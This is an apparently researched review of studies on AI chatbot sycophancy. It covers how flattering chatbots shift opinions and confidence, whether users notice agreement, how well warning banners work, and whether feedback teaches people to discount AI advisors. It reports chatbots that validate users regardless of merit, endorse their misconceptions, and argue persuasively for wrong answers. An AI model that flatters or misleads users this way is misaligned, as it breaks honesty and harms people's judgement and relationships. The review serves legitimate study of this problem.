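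The measured effect of AI flattery can depend on what it is compared with. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), participants discussed political topics such as gun control with chatbots that either validated or disputed their views. According to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, the sycophantic chatbot made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme than in the control group, and the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. Comparing the two chatbots directly would give a difference of 4.96 points, nearly twice the effect of the flattery alone. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make opinions significantly more extreme.

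Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal quarrels had no neutral chatbot and no group without a chat. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot in a study of 1,099 people discussing conflicts. After one conversation, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more or consider their perspective less. In a separate three-week study, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with a challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people with a neutral one.

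This suggests that disapproval explains part of what Cheng and colleagues found, though blaming the other person isn't quite the same as feeling in the right. The comparison would also understate the effect of flattery if Ibrahim and colleagues' participants took neutral replies as quiet approval, as readers in Cheng and colleagues' trials did.

Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison with no chat has the opposite weakness, because a chatbot can be better than nothing and still worse than an honest one. Across their tasks, the gap was about 0.011 standard deviations wider for each extra percentage point of supporting arguments. An even-handed chatbot, with 50% supporting arguments instead of 62%, might therefore have narrowed the gap by about 0.35 standard deviations instead of 0.22. This is a rough guess, because nobody tested such a chatbot, but it implies that ordinary flattery cancelled more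 than a third of the possible benefit.

The effect of flattery also depends on the task. A chatbot that helps with a tax bill or a shared fund can do the sums and explain the rules even while politely agreeing with the user. Even the baseline chatbot devoted 38% of its arguments to the other side. In Batista and Griffiths' number game, by contrast, people needed examples that didn't fit their guess, and the default chatbot helped much less than random examples did.

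When someone describes a quarrel to a chatbot, it has only their account of what happened. Cheng and colleagues found that their sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which is the information the user most needs. People also have more pride at stake in a quarrel than in a tax calculation, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may do more harm where people's identity or ego is involved.

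A flattering chatbot can change people's minds even about politics, which involves their identity. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, while a control group recorded their own views. When the researchers gave the chatbot no position to defend, it was sycophantic in 98% of conversations. It still moved people 0.37 points on an 11-point scale towards "not far enough", and the shift was larger among those who had disagreed with that view.

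In this study, sycophancy was associated with participants feeling persuaded, but not with changes in their opinions. The lack of association with opinion change is only weak evidence that flattery has no influence, because the researchers did not assign sycophancy at random and only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked it. The study shows that a chatbot can flatter people while moving them towards its own position, so their opinions may become less extreme without becoming better founded.

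Finally, researchers measure different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues mostly asked people how they felt and what they intended to do, while Maier and colleagues measured choices with money at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann measured both choices and confidence. Compared with no chat, the more sycophantic chatbot hardly affected choices, but it made people more confident that the right decision lay in the direction they had been leaning. The gap in confidence between the two groups grew by 0.12 standard deviations.

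Conlon and Schwardmann treat people's greater certainty after using the baseline chatbot as a sign that they had learned something. But the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty at least as much, without making people any more accurate than the baseline chatbot did. Certainty is therefore poor evidence of learning. The researchers would have concluded that strong flattery polarizes people if they had measured only confidence, and that it doesn't if they had measured only choices.

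## Whether users notice AI flattery and whether warnings protect them

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot almost as useful as the baseline one, although it argued mostly for what they were already leaning towards. They may not have noticed, or they may have noticed and not minded. If people miss flattery, a warning might be enough to protect them. But if flattery works even on people who recognize it as insincere, as Chan and Sengupta's leaflet experiments suggest, a warning won't help much.

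### Knowing that chatbots flatter and catching one at it

Dan Jurafsky, senior author of Cheng and colleagues' study, told Stanford University (2026) that "users are aware that models behave in sycophantic and flattering ways" but don't realise that this makes them more self-centred and dogmatic. Yet participants in the study rated the flattering and non-flattering chatbots as equally objective, and the university takes this to mean that they couldn't tell when an AI was being too agreeable.

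A woman may know that chatbots flatter people and still think that the one she is using is right about her sister. In Friestad and Wright's terms, she has the persuasion knowledge but hasn't applied it to this reply.

Equal ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem that users missed the flattery. The unflattering chatbot disapproved of what participants had done, and some of them may have marked it down as biased against them. Rathje and colleagues found something similar in political conversations, where people considered chatbots that agreed with them unbiased and ones that disagreed highly biased, although both kinds were designed to take a side. For example, a chatbot that says gun control works sounds accurate to someone who already believes it.

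It's reasonable to judge an advisor by whether it agrees with you, since your own opinion is often the best evidence you have. But this test can't detect a flatterer, who will agree with you whether or not you're right.

An early experiment, *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), had one group answer factual questions with a version of ChatGPT built to be sycophantic, while another group used the standard version. Participants could check the answers and then decide whether to keep using the chatbot. Those with the sycophantic version reported less trust in it than the other group did in theirs, and their choices also showed less trust. So people can catch a sycophantic chatbot when it endorses something they can look up, but most of the flattery in this report concerns things they can't look up.

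### The flattery people catch

People recognise flattery even when there are no facts to check, if there is enough of it. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) used Gemini to write replies to people describing a conflict at home or at work, with five levels of validation. The first level questioned the user's view, the second took no side, the third offered polite and limited support, the fourth sided with the user and praised them, and the fifth glorified them.

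About 1,000 people read the conflicts and rated the replies on six statements, for example that the AI was just saying what they wanted to hear, or that it would have agreed even if they were clearly in the wrong. Participants rated replies as more sycophantic as the validation grew stronger, with an especially large increase between polite support and outright siding. Trust and perceived competence were higher for neutral or politely supportive replies than for critical ones, but fell for sycophantic replies.

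People noticed the flattery and thought less of the flatterer, which is encouraging for the optimistic view. Their opinion fell less in some of the personal conflicts, though. When the conflict was about a personal relationship, they even found the most extravagant reply warmer than the next most extravagant one. People may be most forgiving of flattery in conversations about personal conflicts, where it does the most harm.

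Yu and Rau's participants could also notice flattery more easily than a real user can. They were reading about somebody else's conflict, like Campbell and Kirmani's onlookers, and the reported statistics imply that each person rated about ten replies. Someone who has just read a neutral answer will find a gushing one suspicious, but a person using a chatbot at home sees only one answer, about her own situation.

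Real chatbots are usually less blatant, too. Yu and Rau collected replies from ten current models to 20 real conflicts and had the models rate the replies on the same six statements. Average scores were mostly low to moderate. The most sycophantic models, GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8, averaged a little over 4.3 on the seven-point scale, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest. Models don't rate replies quite as people do, so these scores are only a rough guide, but most of the replies don't seem to have glorified the user.

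Users may recognise flattery by the combination of praise and agreement. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either paid compliments or kept a neutral tone and, independently, either kept a balanced view or shifted towards the user's. It might tell a user worried about safety that this was "a very thoughtful concern", or it might start to agree about the risks without praising the user.

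When the chatbot paid compliments, shifting its view made it seem less authentic and lowered trust, but shifting its view had the opposite effect when it kept a neutral tone.

Sun and Wang suggest that friendly signals add up until they cross a threshold and begin to look like a strategy. For example, a colleague who compliments you seems pleasant, and one who changes his mind to agree with you seems reasonable, but if he does both at once, you start to wonder what he wants.

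A company that tries to fix sycophancy by training its chatbot to stop saying "What a great question!" removes the clue that made users suspicious. If the chatbot keeps agreeing with them, they may trust it more than before, even though they have less reason to.

Tone seems to affect whether people suspect a chatbot much more than whether it influences them. The Decoder reports that Cheng and colleagues also compared warm, human-sounding replies with more machine-like ones, and that changing the style didn't protect people from being influenced.

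### What suspicious users do

Some users have become quite good at noticing when chatbots flatter them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched the ChatGPT forum on Reddit for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. They then read them for the ways people said they had detected sycophancy.

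The most obvious clue was stock praise, such as replies that opened with "Beautiful" or "Perfect" whatever the question. Other users relied on what they already knew. One, who was building a start-up, gave ChatGPT deliberately weak business ideas and found that it supported them too. Some put the same question to another chatbot or compared the answer with a book. Others noticed ChatGPT contradicting itself by reversing its earlier answers about car repairs or dental care.

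Except for spotting stock praise, these methods all give users some idea of what an honest answer would look like, which the chatbot's reply can't do. The start-up founder's test is particularly good because an honest advisor and a flatterer differ most when judging bad work.

Users who noticed the flattery responded in different ways. Many wrote standing instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them. One had learned to ask open questions that gave no hint of the preferred answer. Some switched to another chatbot, and some stopped discussing personal matters with AI. Others ignored the praise, including one whose eyes, in the researchers' paraphrase, now "automatically jump to where the actual content starts".

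That last habit is discounting learned from experience, as the optimistic view predicts. But the user discounts only the compliments. The "actual content" may be just as sycophantic, and Batista and Griffiths' number game suggests that sycophantic content does more harm than compliments.

Another user began to discount ChatGPT's praise only after it had convinced them that a project would succeed. When they learned that the encouragement was automatic, they lost all confidence in the project and gave it up, no longer able to tell what was real. The user seems to have taken the discovery that the praise was worthless as evidence that the project was bad, but it was not evidence either way, and the project may have been good.

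Noshin and colleagues studied people who went to a forum to talk about flattery, so they can't say how common such vigilance is. Even there, by the researchers' rough word-count estimates, about 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about the flattery, and a similar share expressed concern. Some users said that ChatGPT's validation had helped them through trauma or loneliness, and they saw no reason to defend themselves against it.

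### The agreement people miss

When an AI flatters people without complimenting them, most seem to notice very little. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students new to machine learning to repair two faulty programs. Each program had four planted errors, such as failing to shuffle the data before splitting it for testing. The students had help from one chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and another that corrected them.

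The researchers designed the chatbots to be alike in everything else. A separate AI worked out what the student had misunderstood and passed this to whichever chatbot was answering. When the student had made no mistake, the two chatbots were supposed to behave the same way. The corrective chatbot was also warm, and might begin with "Great idea" before explaining the problem.

Students relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of their interactions with the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% with the corrective one. With the agreeable chatbot, they also corrected fewer of their misconceptions and ended up with worse programs. But 71% said they noticed no difference between the two chatbots, and they rated both equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

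The study is small, but it is worrying for anyone who expects people to learn to discount flattery, because the students could see how accurate their programs were. They couldn't tell from the score how accurate a program would have been with franker advice. Each student also used the two chatbots on different programs, so they could easily blame a worse result on a harder problem.

Larger experiments on everyday tasks also found that users didn't mark down a sycophantic chatbot. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. One version put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. The researchers first tested each version by having a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer:

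| Version of the chatbot | Right answers after sustained pressure | Accepted the user's assumptions unquestioned |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 20% |
| Default | 59.6% | 50% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 59% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 72% |

(The second column of figures comes from a separate test, using personal questions and conflicts.)

Then 200 people each discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They rated the objective version worst. It averaged 3.66 for respect on a five-point scale, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and people trusted it less than the default. They rated the default and the two sycophantic versions about the same, including on trust.

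Nobody in the discussions saw the chatbot give in on 9 questions out of 10, so the results don't show that people prefer a chatbot that does. Participants exchanged opinions with it about plastic bags and working hours, where there was no right answer for it to abandon, and each of them met only one version. Naveed and Fain didn't ask whether participants had noticed any sycophancy, so the equal ratings could mean that they missed it or that they liked it.

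Tone is one likely reason users penalized the objective chatbot so heavily for its honesty here but did not penalize Bo and colleagues' corrective chatbot. Bo and colleagues kept tone similar across their chatbots, whereas Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the objective version's disagreement from the effect of how it was worded. People may also accept correction more readily about a program they know they don't understand than about their politics.

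People notice flattery when a chatbot praises them lavishly, abruptly changes its mind while complimenting them, or agrees with something they know is false. They tend to miss agreement given in a neutral tone, and when a chatbot accepts their assumptions, there is almost nothing to notice. For example, if someone asks how to make her selfish brother apologise and the chatbot offers three good ways to do it, the sycophancy is its failure to ask whether he is selfish or owes her an apology.

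### Three banners above a chat window

If people miss this sort of agreement, the obvious remedy is to tell them about it. The warning-label experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether that helps. They had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute of their own, over eight turns, with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. Some saw no label. The others saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout:

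- The first stated only that the chatbot was AI and not human.
- The second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The third added to this that such validation harms people's relationships and well-being.

The table shows how each group differed from the people who saw no label, in standard deviations (Cohen's d). The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

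| | AI label | Sycophancy label | Sycophancy and harm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its morals | no clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | no clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | no clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning | no clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
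| Willingness to repair | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

The AI label had no detectable effect. The two sycophancy labels made people think somewhat less of the chatbot, but the changes in how right they felt and how willing they were to repair things could all be due to chance.

That doesn't show that the labels protect no one. Before the experiment, the researchers decided that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter, and that they would call a label ineffective only if its confidence interval ruled out a benefit that large. For feeling in the right, neither sycophancy label meets this standard, because the intervals include reductions as large as 0.19 and 0.20. For willingness to repair, the harm label meets it and the plain sycophancy label narrowly misses it.

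A rough calculation indicates how much protection the experiment could have missed. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, which used a similar chatbot, flattered people felt 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who had talked to an unflattering one. If such ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, a reduction of 0.20 standard deviations would equal 0.3 points, or nearly 30% of the effect of the flattery. The best estimate for the harm label, 0.09 standard deviations, would equal about 13%. Either reduction would be useful for a single line of text, but most of the influence would remain.

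The figures also don't clearly show that the labels changed opinions of the chatbot more than they changed its influence. The harm label lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and users' sense of being in the right by 0.09. Only one of these results is statistically significant by the usual test, but they are almost the same size. The contrast with perceived objectivity is sharper for willingness to repair, which the same label barely changed.

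Everyone in the experiment talked to the sycophantic chatbot, so we can't tell whether the labels made people more discerning or just more suspicious. A label that lowers trust in every chatbot would also make people disregard honest ones. In the drafts example, a writer who mistook the honest advisor for the flatterer would be 51% sure that a praised draft was good when she should be 83% sure. To find out whether a label has this effect, researchers would need to put it above an honest chatbot as well.

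Legislators are already interested in labels. Ibrahim and colleagues cite California's SB 243 and New York's S9051B, but point out that recent proposals have focused mainly on the label that had no effect, which tells users they are talking to an AI.

Warnings seem to have worked no better in political discussions. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju (2026) found that labels didn't stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident.

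### Why people trust the chatbot less and still follow it

The banners may have done little to change the chatbot's influence partly because they barely changed what people thought of it. In the drafts example, suppose that a writer thinks there is a 10% chance that her advisor is the flatterer. When it praises a draft, she should be 78% confident that the draft is good. If a banner doubles her suspicion to 20%, her confidence should fall only to 74%. Her suspicion would have to rise to 50% for her confidence to fall to 63%. So even someone who reasons perfectly will hardly respond to a warning that makes her slightly more suspicious, which could account for most of what Ibrahim and colleagues found.

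Another possibility is that people didn't think the warning applied to them. The banner said that the chatbot may agree "even when you are wrong". Someone who is sure she was right to leave a friend off the guest list can believe that warning and still think the chatbot is agreeing with her because she is right. Ibrahim and colleagues connect this with the third-person effect, people's tendency to believe that a bias affects others but not themselves. The confident writer in the earlier calculation discounted the evidence of flattery for much the same reason.

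A demonstration using a person's own quarrel should be harder to dismiss than a warning banner. Someone who has quarreled with a friend could describe the quarrel to the chatbot from the friend's side and see whether it takes that side too. Naveed and Fain ran this test on their chatbots with 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair telling one conflict from both points of view. The default version told both parties that they weren't at fault in 25% of cases, and the strongly sycophantic version did so in 63%. The test won't always expose the problem, since on these figures the default chatbot would pass three times out of four.

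Ibrahim and colleagues first suggest that warnings address people's considered judgement while flattery works through their feelings. Participants who saw the sycophancy labels felt just as understood, validated and cared for as those who saw no label, as the theory of dual attitudes would predict. But the experiment didn't test whether those feelings were what influenced people, so they may have been pleasant without having any effect.

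A less emotional explanation is that people remember the arguments. Over eight turns, the chatbot explains why it was reasonable to be angry, why the friend should have called first and why anyone would have done the same. The banner gives the user a reason to distrust the chatbot, but she can evaluate those arguments for herself, and many of them will be sound even though a flatterer made them. Conlon and Schwardmann's results lend this some support, since the balance of arguments in a conversation predicted people's choices better than flattering language did.

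On this account, the chatbot misleads her by leaving out her friend's side, and a banner can't supply it. She would have to think of it herself or get it from somebody else. This may be part of why a second opinion helped people with biased advisors when disclosure alone did not. It also supports the remedy Ibrahim and colleagues prefer, which is to change the chatbot so that it presents several perspectives or asks the user questions before reassuring her.

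Finally, they suggest that a warning may give people a false sense of understanding how the system works, and so make them rely on it more. The results offer little support for this. If it were the main effect, users who saw a label should have felt more in the right than those who didn't, but for all three labels the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

### Why a warning can't stand in for experience

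These experiments don't directly test whether people learn to discount flattery. If people who have been told about the flattery can't resist it, those who have to find out for themselves may not do any better, but this is only an inference.

Experience can teach users how much to discount a chatbot's praise, while people who saw the banners were told only that a chatbot "may" be sycophantic. A writer who has sent out seven drafts that a chatbot praised and had four of them rejected knows roughly how far to trust its praise. Someone who has only read a warning has to guess, as Cain's estimators did. The informed user in Chandra and colleagues' model does well largely because she keeps revising her estimate of how often the chatbot flatters. The people who saw banners had one short conversation in which to do this, with nothing in it to check the chatbot against.

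Experience also gives people practice. Campbell and Kirmani's busy customers had too little attention to spare for correcting their first impressions, but someone who corrects for the same kind of compliment a hundred times may come to do it without effort, like the Reddit user who skips past the compliments. A single warned conversation is therefore a poor test of whether people can learn to discount flattery.

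Experience with a chatbot does not necessarily protect users better than a warning banner, even though it lasts longer. The banner at least tells everyone about the flattery. A user who never learns how the other person saw their quarrels may have a hundred pleasant conversations with the chatbot and end up trusting it more.

Many participants in these experiments were not new to chatbots. If Jurafsky is right that users already know chatbots flatter them, the banners told many participants what they already knew, which might also explain why the warnings added so little. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery still affected people after accounting for their familiarity with AI. But familiarity mostly measures how much someone has used a chatbot. A person can ask one about recipes and spreadsheets every day for two years without ever finding out whether its advice about a family member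 was right.

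## Whether reliance falls over repeated rounds, with and without feedback

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people follow an AI advisor's advice less often after it has misled them a few times. Reliance fell only when people had ground-truth feedback, meaning they learned the right answer after each piece of advice. The researchers varied the advisors' accuracy but not their flattery, so the results show whether people learn to discount bad advice from an AI, which is not quite the same as learning to discount its praise.

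### Five conversations with an advisor

Each participant first answered 30 questions on science, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. Every question had two options, and the obvious one was often wrong. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards, and the correct answer is forwards. In the first experiment, people got 49% of the questions right, about the same as guessing.

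They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again. The advisor was a language model, and the researchers had told it to argue for a particular answer, true or false, as persuasively as it could. The first four conversations gave it a track record. A helpful advisor argued for the right answer every time, a mixed advisor half the time and an unhelpful advisor never. In the fifth conversation the advisor always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often the participant came round to its answer:

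| | People | Helpful advisor | Mixed advisor | Unhelpful advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, feedback | 123 | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second experiment, no feedback | 128 | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third experiment, feedback | 106 | 67% | | 21% |
| Third experiment, no feedback | 97 | 38% | | 48% |
| Third experiment, one-line hint, feedback | 103 | 25% | | 6% |
| Third experiment, one-line hint, no feedback | 114 | 19% | | 16% |
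| Fourth experiment, AI advisor, feedback | 140 | 90% | 55% | |
| Fourth experiment, human advisor, feedback | 123 | 51% | 45% | |

In the first two experiments, the last question was the one participants had felt least sure about, which helps explain why so many of them switched. With feedback, they followed the helpful advisor far more often than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right all four times.

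The third experiment is the most informative, because the researchers randomly chose who got feedback. They also ended with the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who followed the advisor gave up a correct answer. With feedback, people followed helpful advisors 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

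Feedback also had a downside. The helpful advisor talked 67% of people out of a right answer when feedback had confirmed its earlier advice, compared with 38% when it hadn't. Similarly, the enemy in Sobel's game earns trust by giving advice that proves correct, then tells one large lie.

Even with feedback, people didn't discount the unhelpful advisor completely. In the last conversation of the first experiment, they followed it 61% of the time, whereas about 40% would have switched by chance. Yet afterwards they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. With two options, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can do the opposite of what it recommends. But participants had seen only four examples and couldn't be sure the pattern would continue.

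The participants were students, except in the fourth experiment. They had five short conversations in one sitting and earned nothing extra for being right. People might learn more over hundreds of conversations, or if mistakes had consequences for them. But these participants showed no sign of starting to learn. In the second experiment, persuasion did not change systematically from one conversation to the next.

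### Catching the mistakes and trusting the advisor anyway

People without feedback caught some of the bad advice. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, which covered questions they felt sure about, they switched to the helpful advisor's answer in 83% of disagreements and to the unhelpful one's in 53%. Afterwards, they also estimated that the unhelpful advisor had been wrong more often. But in the fifth conversation, on a question they were unsure about, they followed both advisors equally.

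Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. Something similar could happen with praise. A man who knows he sings flat may dismiss a chatbot's compliments on his voice as a one-off mistake, and so still believe its praise of his poems.

Participants with feedback knew that the unhelpful advisor was often wrong, but not why. They thought it about equally likely that the advisor had made honest mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. The reason matters with a flatterer because it affects which advice users should discount. If an advisor is ignorant, it will be wrong in both directions and it makes sense to trust both its praise and its criticism less, but a flatterer errs in users' favour, so they should discount its praise and take its rare criticism more seriously.

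People who said they knew more about the subject were no better at resisting persuasion. People who enjoy thinking hard were a little harder to persuade.

### Hints and human advisors

Some people in the third experiment had no conversation and just saw a one-line hint on the screen, supposedly from an AI assistant, about which answer was correct. These hints were much less persuasive than conversations, but with feedback, people still learned to follow the helpful ones more than the unhelpful ones.

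People may learn how much to trust an AI advisor by noticing how often it turns out to be right. This mildly supports the optimistic view, since this kind of learning doesn't require any insight into the advisor's motives. Conversation may strengthen the effect of a good record, which increased the shift in people's confidence by 37 percentage points in conversations and 18 with hints, but the difference between those effects was only just statistically significant.

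In the fourth experiment, each participant had either another person or GPT-5 as an advisor. Participants weren't told which, but 94% of those advised by the AI guessed correctly. Over the five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisors 65% of the time. A better track record made the AI much more persuasive but had no clear effect on how persuasive the human advisors were.

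This may be because the human advisors often couldn't explain the answers they had to defend. One supported a true claim by saying that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Someone who hears arguments like that may attribute the advisor's record to luck. Whatever the reason, people who had feedback paid at least as much attention to an AI's record as to a person's, which removes one worry about applying older research on human advisors to chatbots.

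### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in AI advisors starts high and is "lost rather than gained". They had expected people to distrust the AI at first and rely on it more as it proved itself. In the fourth experiment, the AI won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation and 90% after four rounds of good advice, which was not a significant increase. In the first experiment, the unhelpful advisor's success rate fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth, and the mixed advisor's fell from 77% to 54%.

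That is mostly right, but a good record also seems to add some trust. In the fourth experiment, the helpful advisor was always right in the first conversation but only half the time in the last, which made its task harder. Compared with a first conversation in which the advisor was also sometimes wrong, a good record raised its success rate from 74% to 90%. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the result was weaker when they analysed it another way.

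People who start out trusting a chatbot need evidence against it before they will discount what it tells them. If they never catch it flattering them, their trust stays the same.

### Flattery by the advisors

The researchers didn't assign flattery, but some advisors used it. An AI model labelled 3,563 conversations from the four experiments for 14 features, including whether the advisor complimented the participant's intelligence or reasoning. The AI advisors did this in 33% of their conversations and the human advisors in 3%.

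Flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with success. After adjusting for other features of the conversation, the odds that an AI advisor would win a disagreement were 1.83 times as high if it had flattered the participant. For example, a 70% success rate without flattery would correspond to 81% with it. In an analysis of only the advisor's opening message, the odds were 2.49 times as high with flattery.

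This doesn't prove that the flattery persuaded anyone. An advisor might compliment people who are already starting to agree with it. Looking at the advisor's opening message reduces this problem, since the participant had sent only one message by then. But something about the participant's message could still have both prompted the compliment and made the person easier to persuade.

The advisors also used compliments to help persuade people to change their answers, whereas a sycophantic chatbot usually compliments people while agreeing with them. If the effect is real, it suggests that flattery can make people more open to correction as well as more confident.

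### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

In Yaniv and Kleinberger's earlier research, people could tell good advisors from bad ones without feedback, but Jones and colleagues' participants couldn't. This may be because the design removed the clue people normally use, which is how often the advisor agrees with them. Every advisor agreed with the participant in exactly two of the first four conversations, and participants had been very confident about all four questions.

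Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people judge advisors by adding up how often the advice agrees or disagrees with their own answers, giving more weight to the answers they felt sure about. Suppose you are certain that a film came out in 1994 and an advisor insists it was 1987. You can conclude that the advisor is unreliable without looking anything up. If you were only guessing, you would learn much less from the disagreement.

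The researchers tested this by briefly showing people two boxes of dots and asking which contained more. The computer adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. After each answer, one of four computer-generated advisors gave an opinion, and participants could revise their answer and their confidence. The researchers measured influence by how much people's confidence changed, which captures the effect of agreement as well as disagreement. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual answers.

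In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisors reached their opinions independently of the participant. Two were right 80% of the time and two were right 60%. People gave more weight to the more accurate advisors, and feedback made no reliable difference. Judging an independent advisor by how often it agrees with you works quite well.

The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated accuracy from agreement. Some advisors were accurate but often disagreed with the participant, while others were inaccurate but agreed most of the time, including with five out of six of the participant's mistakes. Without feedback, people rated the agreeable advisors as more competent, and accuracy made no detectable difference to their ratings. Accuracy had some effect on how much the advisors influenced them, but agreement had a larger effect.

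With feedback, accuracy mattered more and agreement mattered less, but people still rated the agreeable advisors more highly and were more influenced by them, even among equally accurate advisors.

### How a flatterer scores

Agreement can be a good guide to an honest advisor and a terrible one to a flatterer. Suppose a user faces questions with two possible answers, and she is right with probability a. An independent advisor is right with probability b. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

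chance of agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

If she is right 70% of the time and the advisor is right 80% of the time, they agree on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the questions. A flatterer simply repeats her answer, so it agrees every time and is right whenever she is:

| Advisor | How often it agrees with her | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 70% | 100% |
| Independent, 80% accurate | 62% | 80% |
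| Coin toss | 50% | 50% |
| Constant flatterer | 100% | 70% |

A user who ranks advisors by how often they agree with her will put the independent ones in the right order, but she will rank the flatterer above all of them, including the perfect one. Giving more weight to the answers she felt sure about doesn't help, because the flatterer agrees with those too.

She could still catch the flatterer if she knew how often she was wrong. She is right 70% of the time, so even a perfect advisor would agree with ten of her answers in a row less than 3% of the time. But if she overrated herself, like the confident writer in the drafts example, and thought she was right 95% of the time, she would expect a perfect advisor to agree with ten in a row about 60% of the time. People can be badly wrong about how often they are right. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, which used deliberately difficult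 questions, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect.

Feedback would help a user, but how much depends on what she does with it. If she only counted how often the advisor was right, she would need about 170 questions, on average, to reach odds of 125 to 1 that she had a flatterer that is right 70% of the time rather than an honest advisor that is right 80% of the time.

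She could reach the same odds in about ten questions by looking only at her own mistakes. The honest advisor would endorse a fifth of them and the flatterer would endorse them all, so each endorsed mistake multiplies the odds that her advisor is a flatterer by five. Three endorsed mistakes are enough, so she would learn about as fast as the writer with the three failed drafts.

People who get feedback seem to notice more than how often an advisor is right. In Pescetelli and Yeung's third experiment, three advisors were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, but one tended to agree when the participant felt sure and another when the participant felt unsure. With feedback, participants rated the advisor that agreed when they were unsure as more competent, perhaps because it told them more that they didn't already know. Without feedback, they were most influenced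 by the advisor that agreed when they were sure, although the difference in influence between these two advisors could have been due to chance.

### Choosing between an accurate advisor and an agreeable one

Chatbot users can also decide which advisor to ask. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) ran nine experiments with 360 people on how they choose between advisors. In the most relevant ones, participants placed historical events, such as the first four-minute mile, on a timeline. One advisor gave dates close to the right answer, while the other gave dates close to the participant's own initial guess. The second advisor's dates were on average about 4 years from that guess and 16 years from the truth.

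Participants answered 10 to 15 questions with each advisor and then chose between them on later questions. They picked the agreeable advisor 51% of the time without feedback and 17% of the time with it. This difference is the clearest evidence that people will abandon an advisor that merely repeats their opinion, and participants learned to do so in a few minutes.

Without feedback, some participants always chose the advisor that copied them, some never did, and many were in between. If they had judged only by agreement, nearly all of them should have chosen it. Some participants may have known enough history to recognise good advice, or seen little point in asking an advisor who would repeat their own guess.

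These participants had an advantage over most chatbot users because they met an honest advisor and an agreeable one in turn and could compare them. Someone who uses only one chatbot can only guess what a franker one would have said. The agreeable advisor also appeared only as a marker on a timeline and never praised anyone's knowledge of history, so the experiment can't show whether praise would have made it harder for participants to stop relying on it.

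### The experiment nobody has published

No published experiment appears to have done all three things needed to test directly whether people learn to discount AI flattery: assign people to a flattering chatbot, have them use it repeatedly, and tell some of them the outcome after each round.

Several studies come close to testing this. In Batista and Griffiths' number game, people played three rounds with a sycophantic chatbot but weren't told between rounds whether their guesses were right. In *Flattering to Deceive*, people could check a sycophantic chatbot's answers, but they got feedback only if they chose to check. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to receive flattery for three weeks, but the conversations were about personal matters, where there was usually no right answer to reveal.

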